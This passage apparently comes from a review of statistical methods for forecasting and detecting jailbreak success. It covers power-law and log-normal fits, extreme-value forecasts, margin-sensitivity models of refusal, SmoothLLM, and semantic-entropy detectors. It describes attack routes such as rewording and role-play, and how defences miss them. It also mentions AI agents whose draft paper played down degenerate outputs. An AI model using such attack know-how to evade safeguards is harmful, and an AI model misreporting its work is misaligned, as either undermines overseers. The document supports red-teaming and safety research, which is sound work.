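SABER's forecasts beyond the measured range depend on the exponent α staying fixed as N grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out when this should happen in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If a prompt fails with probability p on each attempt, its chance of surviving N attempts is (1−p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, faster than any power of N. A power law can appear only in the average over prompts, because prompts with high p fail early and those with ever lower p remain.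 They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). A Beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to α.

Their theorem also explains an exception in data on repeated jailbreak attempts against several models, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law predicts. Jailbreaking succeeded on every prompt in that test within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the increase.

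The condition concerns the hardest prompts, about which a small sample provides the least information. Kazdan and colleagues identify problems with ignoring the spread and extending a straight line through success rates on logarithmic axes. The points on the line all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and they are not equally precise. The pattern that dominates at small N can also differ from the one that dominates at large N. On real data, this method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

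In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. Biroli took 400 harmful prompts from AdvBench, made 10,000 randomly perturbed versions of each, and sampled one answer per version from two Qwen 2.5 models. If the power law held, the exponent would settle at a fixed value. For the 7B model, it rose from 0.33 at N = 30 to 0.89 at N = 3,000 with Granite Guardian as the judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 with the stricter HarmBench judge.

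Biroli instead models p as roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across prompts. (The full model also separates a prompt's own resistance from its susceptibility to perturbation.) A log-normal distribution has fewer prompts extremely close to p = 0 than a Beta distribution with small α, so the remaining prompts break faster as N grows.

To compare the forecasts, Biroli fitted each curve to data from up to 100 versions per prompt and extended it to 10,000. For the 7B model, the forecasts of the unbroken share missed by these factors on average:

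| Labels | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| HarmBench judge | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The factor of 1.94 and SABER's 1.66 points measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If 5% of requests remain unbroken and the forecast is 9.7%, that forecast is too high by a factor of 1.94, but the forecast of ASR@N is wrong by less than 5 points. That error may not matter to someone who wants to know whether most requests will break, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know how many will remain unbroken.

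A forecast that keeps the exponent fixed while the true exponent rises will overestimate how many requests stay unbroken, and so underestimate the risk. Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors tend to be underestimates. They don't know why, but a rising exponent is one plausible explanation.

The judge's errors weaken Biroli's own evidence. Biroli labelled 500 answers from the 3B model by hand and estimated that only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, against 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 prompts that were hardest to break, only 2 of the 97 labelled answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. The measured p for those prompts is therefore mostly the judge's error rate, and those prompts shape the curve at large N. The main objection still holds because the exponent also rises under the stricter judge. However, the comparison covers two fairly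 small models and mostly one kind of perturbation, so it doesn't show that a log-normal curve would predict better than SABER on the attacks and models that Feng and colleagues tested.

Neither curve shows whether prompts that never failed in testing would eventually fail. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 43 of the 400 prompts never failed in 10,000 attempts each on the 7B model. This shows only that p is below about 0.0003 for each of them, with 95% confidence. ASR@N will eventually approach 100% if p is positive for all 43, but will level off at about 89% if p is zero for all of them, for example because a filter always blocks the request. Feng and colleagues offer a version of their formula that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but the tester has to estimate that share, and 100 attempts per request provide very little information about it.

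### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the largest p among tens of thousands of prompts from measurements of only a few hundred, rather than how many prompts will fail after repeated attempts. They call p the elicitation probability. The later prompts are new but come from the same source as the tested ones.

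They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from many different distributions behave in one of three ways. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Emil Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ then falls along a straight line once ψ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

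In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has p above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.001. The corresponding values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −log p by 0.75. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies −log p by 0.75 again. One prompt in 10,000 should then have −log p below 5.18, or p above about 0.006. The worst prompt in 100,000 should have p of about 0.02, twenty times the highest level in the test.

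Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They measured p for 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate the risk.

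The forecasts can be far off, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02. But ten data points are few to base a forecast on, and the result depends on which prompts are in the test.

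Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one specific sentence, because a tester can compute that from token probabilities without sampling. A model could give the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the test included only cases where no prompt among the first 100 had p above 0.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

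### Level and spread, not variance

None of these methods uses behavioural variance as an input. SABER estimates the level of p and its spread across requests from success counts, and the Gumbel method uses the highest values of p. When p is below one half, the variance p(1−p) rises with p, so ranking prompts by variance gives the same order as ranking them by failure probability. Variation therefore does predict rare failures on the same prompts, but only because it is another measure of how often they fail. Above one half, it becomes misleading, because a prompt that fails 98% of the time has the same variance as one that fails 2% of the time.

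Averaging the variance over a set of prompts loses even more information. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average of p(1−p) is 0.067. A set in which every prompt has p = 7.3% has the same average variance. After 100 attempts, 74% of the prompts in the first set have failed at least once, compared with over 99.9% in the second.

Sampling the most variable prompts also gives little information about rare failures. Kazdan and colleagues derive the best way to divide a fixed number of samples between prompts when forecasting the failure rate after k attempts. Their formula gives the most samples to prompts whose probability of failure on each attempt is p = 1/(2k). For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, these prompts fail about once in 2,000 answers, so they look stable in a small test. A prompt with p = 0.5 has the highest possible variance but needs almost no further sampling, because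 it is almost certain to fail long before the thousandth attempt. In practice the tester doesn't know p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues sample next from whichever prompts have the fewest failures so far. This clearly helped in simulations where a few prompts failed very rarely and many failed easily, but they found its separate effect difficult to isolate on real data.

All of these forecasts assume that the process that produced the test data will also produce the later failures. Kazdan and colleagues require every attempt to be an independent draw with a fixed p, which rules out an attacker who learns from earlier refusals. Feng and colleagues' α and β describe one set of requests under one attack method, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes. Biroli's fit predicted the results for held-out prompts, but those were a random half of the same collection. Jones and colleagues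 assume that test prompts and later prompts have the same distribution, and leave shifts between the two for future work. The assumption can fail even without an attacker or a new kind of user, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

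## Whether variation at a fixed prompt predicts failure on an altered one

Rewording a prompt can change p, so a good estimate of p for the original wording is not enough to predict failure on the altered prompt. The estimate still helps if the prompts that fail occasionally as written are also the ones that fail most after a change. Whether they are depends on two quantities, and repeated sampling measures only one of them.

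### Margin and sensitivity

Suppose a model makes a single choice between refusing and complying. The margin m is how strongly it favours refusing, measured in log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying, at temperature 1. With only two options, the softmax formula gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m/T))

A perturbation adds a shift to the margin. Assume the shifts are random and average zero, with standard deviation s, which is the prompt's sensitivity. The decision flips, meaning that compliance becomes the likelier answer, when a shift takes the margin below zero. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the chance of a flip is

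Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With T = 1 and s = 2 for every prompt, the results look like this:

| Margin | Compliance with the original wording | Variance p(1−p) | Rewordings that flip the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 31% |
| 2.94 | 5% | 0.0475 | 7% |
| 6.91 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03% |

As in the earlier two-token example, a small margin makes answers both more variable and easier to flip, so ranking the prompts by variance also ranks them by fragility.

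This works because every prompt in the table has the same sensitivity. The chance of a flip depends on the ratio m/s, and repeated answers to one wording contain no information about s, because nothing has moved the margin. Two prompts at T = 1 show how much this can matter:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with the original wording | 5% | 0.1% |
| Margin m | 2.94 | 6.91 |
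| Sensitivity s | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance that 20 answers include a compliant one | 64% | 2% |
| m/s | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Rewordings that flip the decision | 2 in a billion | 8% |
| Chance that at least one of 25 rewordings flips it | almost zero | 89% |
| Average compliance across rewordings | 5.5% | 10% |

A tester who sampled twenty answers to each would probably flag A and pass B, although B is far more fragile. The flag is justified, since A fails fifty times as often as B on the original wording, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the prompt is reworded.

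Variation is a good guide to fragility if sensitivity differs little between prompts, or if the more sensitive prompts also tend to have smaller margins, but a poor one if many sensitive prompts have large margins. The algebra can't show which of these holds for real models.

Even the margin is hard to measure by sampling. Twenty answers without compliance rule out only margins below about 1.8. The amount of variation also depends on temperature. At T = 0.5, the model complies with prompt A 0.3% of the time instead of 5%, so its answers look steady, but the margin and the chance of flipping are unchanged.

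The model leaves out a good deal. An attacker writing a jailbreak looks for changes that lower the margin rather than altering the prompt at random, so the largest available shift matters more than the typical one. Sensitivity also depends on the kind of change, since adding typing errors to a prompt may change the answers very little, while adding a role-play setting may change them a lot.

### Two barriers, fitted separately

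Biroli, whose log-normal forecasts the previous section described, fitted a model that separates a prompt's resistance from its response to perturbation. If b is a harmful prompt and a is one altered version of it, the chance that an answer complies is

p = exp(−α_b − η_ba/T)

The first term, α_b, is the prompt's base barrier, which limits compliance to at most exp(−α_b) for every altered version. The second term, η_ba, is an extra barrier specific to the alteration. It is never negative, and across alterations of one prompt it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β_b.

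The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so 1/β_b also measures how much the barrier varies from one alteration to the next. It is therefore the simple model's closest counterpart to sensitivity. Biroli calls β the "susceptibility" because a larger β means smaller extra barriers, which leave more of the altered versions near the ceiling.

Five numbers then describe a language model across prompts: the mean μ_α and standard deviation σ_α of the base barrier, the mean μ_β and standard deviation σ_β of log β, and the correlation ρ between the base barrier and log β.

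| Model | μ_α | σ_α | μ_β | σ_β | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before chat training | 0.56 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.72 | −1.97 | 1.76 | −0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.81 | 0.63 | −0.90 | 0.49 | +0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.14 | 1.29 | −2.09 | 1.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.36 | −0.46 |

For a typical prompt on Gemma, the ceiling is exp(−2.68), or 7%, and the average extra barrier is only about 0.4, so the failure probability is similar across most altered versions and not far below the ceiling. Llama's typical ceiling is 63%, but its average extra barrier is about 7, so it complies with some altered versions of a prompt more than half the time and with others almost never.

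Prompts with high base barriers tend to have small, fairly uniform extra barriers where ρ is positive, and larger, more varied ones where it is negative. The sign differs even between the two Qwen chat models, which share a developer and a generation. In Llama, where the correlation is strongest, the base barrier accounts for only about 27% of the variation in log β. A tester therefore could not reliably infer one of these quantities from the other for a given prompt, and a rule that worked on one model could give wrong predictions on another.

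This evidence about repeated sampling is indirect because Biroli inferred α from altered prompts, as the upper limit on the model's compliance with them, rather than by resampling the original prompt. Most of the alterations were random noise added to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens), and Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each model. The fitted values also depend on the judge model, Granite, which is error-prone. Gemma's ρ has a standard error of 0.28, so it could be close to zero.

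The base barrier α can still be useful even though the sign of ρ varies. Combining the fitted numbers with Biroli's formula for a prompt's average compliance across altered versions gives a correlation between α and the logarithm of that average of roughly −0.75 for Llama and −0.99 for Gemma. The correlation is strong partly because the formula contains α. Still, α would be a useful predictor if a tester could obtain it from repeated answers to the original prompt, but nobody has shown in these experiments that this is possible.

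A more direct measurement, how often the model failed on some altered versions of a prompt, did predict failures on other versions, at least for the same kind of alteration. Biroli estimated each prompt's average compliance from 100 altered versions with 300 answers each, and again from 10,000 altered versions with one answer each. The logarithms of the two estimates had a correlation of 0.85 on the 3B Qwen model and 0.96 on the 7B one.

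Biroli trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of a network's internal values) on the 3B model's state at the end of an altered prompt, before the model began its answer. On held-out data, the probe explained 69% of the variation in log p between altered versions of a prompt. This fits the simple model, in which an alteration first shifts the margin and sampling then acts on the shifted margin.

When compliance is rare, the simple model reduces to p ≈ exp(−m/T), so temperature divides the whole margin. In the other, less favourable result, Biroli found that this form overstated the effect of temperature when used to predict compliance at four new temperatures from data at T = 1. Not dividing α by T reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5. So part of the resistance does not weaken as the temperature rises, and a tester can't expose all of the resistance by sampling at a higher temperature.

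### Evidence that small margins and fragility go together

Researchers have noticed a link between a model's confidence and its sensitivity to wording, mostly on questions with correct answers. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics and programming tasks, each under twelve prompt templates. Their sensitivity score is the average difference in performance between pairs of templates. When answers are marked right or wrong, this is the chance that two randomly chosen templates give different results, so a question answered correctly under nine of the twelve templates scores 0.41.

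Zhuo and colleagues compared this score with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer as it wrote, and found that higher confidence went with lower sensitivity. The margin model predicts this, since confidence in an answer plays the role of the margin. But they also describe prompt sensitivity as essentially a reflection of confidence, which a correlation can't establish. In their results, sensitivity also depended on the task. One of the Qwen 1.5 models was robust on common-sense questions but the most sensitive of all eight models on mathematics. The models are now old, and none of the tasks involved refusing.

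A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times. One model answered all 132,000 prompts and another scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score had a smaller standard deviation in scores across their eleven versions, and a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.70. The paper calls this relationship a scaling law.

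Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because the mean and standard deviation come from the same eleven scores. Eleven scores of 92 have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of zero. If one of them drops to 20, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 21. Scores are also capped at 100, so an average near the top leaves little room for variation. Larsen's comparison of compliance with stability has the same problem. Some of the rewritten versions contained typing errors, added ambiguity or unrelated background text, so not all of them were paraphrases. The standard deviation measures differences between wordings, with one answer to each, so the experiment doesn't test whether variation in repeated answers to one wording would have predicted those differences.

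Xie and colleagues also tried to increase stability. They found that technical terms and explicit instructions were more common in prompts with high and stable scores, and built a tool that adds such language to a prompt. For code generation, the tool reduced variance across rewordings by 40.7% without lowering average quality. This suggests that sensitivity depends partly on the wording, not only on the underlying task.

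#### Refusal boundary entropy

Heverin measured something similar for refusals in the experiment that altered each refused prompt 25 times. The measure, refusal boundary entropy, is the entropy of the outcomes (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the altered versions of one prompt. It is zero if all 25 outcomes match, and 0.24 bits if there are 24 refusals and one full compliance.

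The median was zero for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 had a higher average and maximum, so its unstable prompts were more numerous or more unstable. Pooling all the altered prompts gives about 0.29 bits for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4.1.

Refusal boundary entropy has the same formula as the entropy of labels in repeated answers. It is high when the margin m is small compared with the shifts s that the alterations cause, so it reflects m/s, while the entropy of repeated answers reflects only m. It is therefore closer to a direct measure of fragility. But it can't serve as evidence that repeated answers predict fragility, because a tester has to alter the prompts to calculate it.

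Heverin found that the request mattered more than the style of rewording. With GPT-4.1, 24.0% of the altered requests for ransomware notes got at least partial compliance, against 9.3% for keylogger code. If the styles produce broadly similar shifts, the differences between requests would come mainly from their margins. But they could equally come from differences in sensitivity, and one answer per altered prompt isn't enough to distinguish the two.

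The most direct support comes from small classifiers that allow or block an action, rather than from chat models. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found that attacks reversed these classifiers' decisions less often when the original margin was larger.

### Steady answers that change with the wording

A model can consistently give one answer to one wording of a question and a different answer to another wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Same Question, Different Answers* by testing 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They turned off random sampling, so differences between answers should come from the wording.

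A model wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. In a second check, a model judged whether each paraphrase requested exactly the same information as the original, and a third check tested whether the two implied each other. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

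Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. On one factual benchmark, for example, taking the most common result across wordings lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 2.3 points but changed the result for 21.8% of questions.

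The 47% figure needs the same caution as a flip rate because a larger set of paraphrases has more chances to include a conflict. Imperfect paraphrases may also explain some of the conflicts. Both problems affect the 23% figure less because it relies on the most common result.

These results rule out the version of the proposal that repeats a prompt at temperature 0, because getting the same answer every time is very weak evidence that a paraphrase will get it too. They don't rule out the version that samples at an ordinary temperature. Greedy decoding gives the same answer repeatedly whether the margin is small or large. A prompt with a margin of 0.1 always gets the same greedy answer, apart from rounding effects, but at temperature 1 it would get the other answer 48% of the time. The questions whose answers changed with the wording in this experiment may well have been the ones with small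 margins. Faghih and colleagues would have needed repeated samples at a higher temperature to find out.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, report an even larger effect of wording, but their evidence is weaker. With greedy decoding on paraphrased prompts, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters gave its most common answer only 23.8% of the time. That figure rose to 55.9% after they removed about a third of the model's parameters and retrained it. The result comes from one very small model, and Flouro and Chadwick work for a company that develops compression methods. In a separate test with 50 factual prompts, the compressed model's answers were less consistent than the original's.

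*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that models mostly refused the requests in standard safety benchmarks as written, but mostly answered them once a rewrite had removed the alarming words. In the simple model, such a request has a large margin and a large sensitivity to this change, like prompt B. Larsen's finding that alarming words go with stable decisions fits this, because the words that make a refusal stable may be the ones it depends on. If so, a test that samples only the original wording would give its best scores to some of the requests that an attacker could most easily rephrase to get an answer. No experiment here measured both repeated answers and the effect of removing the alarming words on the same prompts, so we don't know how often this happens.

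### Consistency and robustness in agents

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still performs well when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

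Their measure of consistent outcomes is behavioural variance under another name. For a task with success rate p, the score is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1−p)

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. Robustness to rewording is the agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Similar ratios measure its robustness to faults, such as a search tool timing out, and to changes in its environment, such as renamed database fields.

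The researchers tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, one with 165 general research tasks and the other with 26 customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, and then attempted five paraphrases of it.

Robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. This is not the pattern we would expect if consistency were a good sign of robustness. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' attempts differ more because these models have more ways to solve a task. This kind of variation may have little to do with weakness.

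The effect of rewording also depended on the task. Paraphrases did little harm to most of the leading models in customer service, but several models lost a good deal of accuracy on the research tasks. This is probably because a customer service agent has only a small set of actions to choose from, so it tends to reach the same result even if it reads a request slightly differently. A research agent may start with a different search and diverge further at each step. In the terms used above, the same model's sensitivity varies with the setting.

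The robustness score compares averages, in which losses on some tasks and gains on others cancel out, so it can't show which tasks are fragile. The comparison shows that consistency and robustness don't always go together across models, but it doesn't test whether an agent's inconsistent tasks are the ones it fails after rewording. The study also measures success at legitimate work and excludes deliberate attacks. The agents ran at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it, and that setting removes most of the variation that the proposal relies on.

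### Guarantees from noisy copies

There is one setting in which agreement between answers does lead to a guarantee about altered inputs. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common decision. Suppose the input is a list of numbers and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the chance that a noisy copy gets the leading decision is at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

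R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and R is called the certified radius.

The formula inverts the earlier flip formula. In the simple model, the share of perturbed prompts that keep their decision is Φ(m/s), so applying Φ⁻¹ to that share gives m/s, the ratio that determines fragility. Smoothing can measure this ratio because the noise changes the input, but repeated answers to an unchanged prompt can't, however many there are. If the boundary between decisions is flat, R is exactly the distance to it. The guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape because a flat one is the worst case.

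For example, suppose the model refuses all 100 noisy copies of a prompt. Then, with 95% confidence, p_A is at least 97% and the certified radius is about 1.9σ. If the model instead refused the original prompt in all 100 samples, the failure probability on that prompt would have the same bound, but there would be no certified radius.

The guarantee applies only to the system that adds noise and takes a vote. The original model, answering once without added noise, can still fail within the radius. The guarantee also covers only small changes of the kind the noise represents. More noise would extend the radius if the votes stayed the same, but too much makes the input unreadable to the model, and the votes start to split. A paraphrase may replace most of the words in a prompt while keeping its meaning, so it is far from the original by any measure based on characters or embeddings.

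SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, applies the idea to text by changing random characters in each copy. Its guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack: the harmful effect comes from a string added to the end of the prompt and disappears once at least k of that string's characters have changed. If the random changes break the attack in a share q of the copies, the chance that a vote over N copies stops it is

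Σ C(N,t) q^t (1−q)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

With ten copies, this probability is 95% for q = 0.7 but 15% for q = 0.3. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. The defence was designed for attacks that add a string of near-nonsense found by automated search. Changing 10% of the characters reduced these attacks' success rate to below 1%.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested cases where the assumption fails. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, many of them role-play scenarios. These prompts have no fragile string to break because the attack lies in their meaning. The paper tested two defenses on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters: SmoothLLM and a version of it that votes over rewrites with the same meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries.

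| Model | Attack success with no defence | With character changes and a vote | With rewrites and a vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe, citing the 14-point rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. They may be right, but the evidence is modest. A difference this large between two sets of 100 prompts would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence. The overall averages are too close to show either harm or benefit. A safer conclusion is that voting gave no detectable protection.

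Under the margin model, it might not, because a successful role-play prompt has already pushed the margin below zero. Changing a few characters barely moves the margin, and a faithful rewrite keeps the role-play scenario, so the model still complies with most copies and the vote favors compliance. The radius formula applies equally to good and bad decisions. If 100 noisy copies of a jailbreak all led to compliance, the formula would certify compliance with the same radius of 1.9σ.

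## Uncertainty estimation and its use to detect attacks

SmoothLLM's vote keeps only the most common decision and discards any disagreement. Researchers who work on uncertainty estimation use that kind of disagreement because it can show that an answer is likely to be wrong. The proposal to treat varied answers as a sign of fragile alignment uses their methods, as do several recent systems that try to detect jailbreaks as they happen.

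### How to estimate a model's confidence

Self-consistency voting runs a model on the same problem several times at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer. If seven of ten attempts at an arithmetic problem end in 26, it returns 26, even if their reasoning differs. Developers use voting to improve accuracy, but the share of attempts that agree can also serve as a confidence score.

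For longer texts, which have no single final answer to count, SelfCheckGPT samples several more answers to the same prompt and compares the original with them sentence by sentence. A sentence is probably true if the other answers support it, and more likely to be made up if they contradict it.

Semantic entropy takes three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model usually checks. Suppose a model answers the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" ten times. Seven answers name Warsaw in various wordings, two name Paris and one names Kraków. The semantic entropy is

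−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits

If all ten answers had named Warsaw, the entropy calculated on their meanings would be zero. Entropy calculated on the exact texts would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, whenever all ten wordings differed, even if they all named the same city.

Token entropy can be calculated from a single answer. At each position, the software computes −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the result is 0.47 bits. This takes little compute for anyone with access to the probabilities, but it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. A model that names Warsaw in every answer may still split the probability of the first token between "She" and "Marie".

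The remaining approach is to ask the model for its confidence, which it can give as a percentage. A variant called P(True) prompts the model with its own answer and the question of whether that answer is true, then uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

### Variety that isn't doubt

Semantic entropy works best on questions with one correct answer. It groups answers by meaning, which removes variation in wording but not variation between equally reasonable answers. For example, a model asked ten times to suggest a name for a cat may give ten different names. The semantic entropy is then 3.32 bits, although none of the answers is wrong.

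Refusals also vary: a model might turn down a request in one line, give a helpline number, or offer a safe alternative. If ten refusals split 5, 3 and 2 between these responses, grouping them by meaning could give an entropy of 1.49 bits. A safety judge would label all ten as refusals, so the entropy of the labels would be zero. When a tester labels answers as refusal, partial help or compliance, the entropy of those labels is in effect semantic entropy with the answers grouped by the model's decision. Label entropy suits the proposal better because variety in how a model refuses does little to predict whether it will stop refusing.

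### What the scores predict

Methods that compare sampled answers assume that consistency indicates confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They tested it on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, and found that it often held.

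How well variation in a model's answers predicts errors depends on the task. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 130 prompts each: school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They sampled five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and used the entropy of the answers to predict whether the majority answer was wrong.

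| | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice questions, all models | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, all models | 0.68 |
| Constraints, all models | 0.96 |

Answer entropy is clearly informative but far from reliable on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The score for GPT-4o is uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because the model made few errors. Arana and colleagues also found that semantic entropy did no better than their simpler measure. This was almost inevitable because the answers were numbers, option letters or pass/fail results, so semantic grouping had few differences in wording to remove.

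The high score on constraints is the most relevant to refusals. For constraints, the software recorded only whether each answer passed or failed, so any disagreement meant that at least one answer had failed. The entropy of these results therefore nearly measures the failure rate, as p(1−p) does for refusals. It misses only prompts on which all five answers fail, and there must have been few of these, given the AUROC of 0.96.

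The main weakness of every method that compares answers is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. A model that gives the same wrong birthplace in ten out of ten answers has a semantic entropy of zero, and preference training can make such uniform answers more common.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scores that don't compare answers, including token probabilities and stated confidence, on 11 models. Most changed little when the prompt or answer was reworded, as they should, but did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

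A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows that an uncertainty estimator can score well on standard tests without evaluating the answer. Their estimator used only the difficulty of each question, so it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Its AUROC was still 0.83, because wrong answers came mostly from hard questions. A jailbreak detector could similarly score well by detecting an unusual type of prompt, without measuring anything about the safeguard.

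### The consistency confound

To detect jailbreaks with semantic entropy, researchers have to use it to predict whether a prompt is an attack rather than whether an answer is false. They reason that a jailbreak brings a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, so repeated answers should be a mixture of refusals and compliance. A detector would sample a few answers and flag the prompt if their entropy was high.

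The margin model from the previous section suggests when this should work. Take a harmful request with a margin of 4 in favour of refusing, and attacks that lower the margin by different amounts:

| Attack lowers the margin by | Compliance | Entropy of the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 1.8% | 0.13 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.025 bits |

Entropy is highest when an attack works about half the time. The strongest attack has the lowest entropy in the table, lower than the unaltered request, because the model complies almost every time. The consistency confound is that semantic entropy is zero both for a model that always gives the same refusal and for one that always gives the same harmful answer.

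The name comes from a paper that AI agents largely wrote. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents do machine learning research with little human help. Three failed. The fourth set out to show that semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks, and when it couldn't, the agents studied why instead.

The tests used Llama and Qwen models and the public benchmarks JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The detector missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures consistently did better. Consistent, formulaic refusals accounted for 73–97% of the misses. The results also changed a great deal with the detector's settings.

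These miss rates overstate the danger of relying on the detector. If a model refuses a harmful prompt every time, failing to flag that prompt lets no harmful answer through. Such a miss matters to a company that wants to identify people who attempt attacks, but much less to one that only wants to block harmful answers. For the second company, the serious misses are prompts that consistently get harmful answers, and any of these would be among the other 3–27%.

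The result may also not hold for standard semantic entropy, because the agents grouped answers by numerical similarity instead of by whether they implied each other. Trehan and Chopra rated AI as having done at least 95% of the experimental design, coding, analysis and writing, and people had to catch degenerate outputs that the first draft played down. However, the paper passed the conference's code audit. The main finding is also plausible without the experiment, because identical answers have zero entropy by definition.

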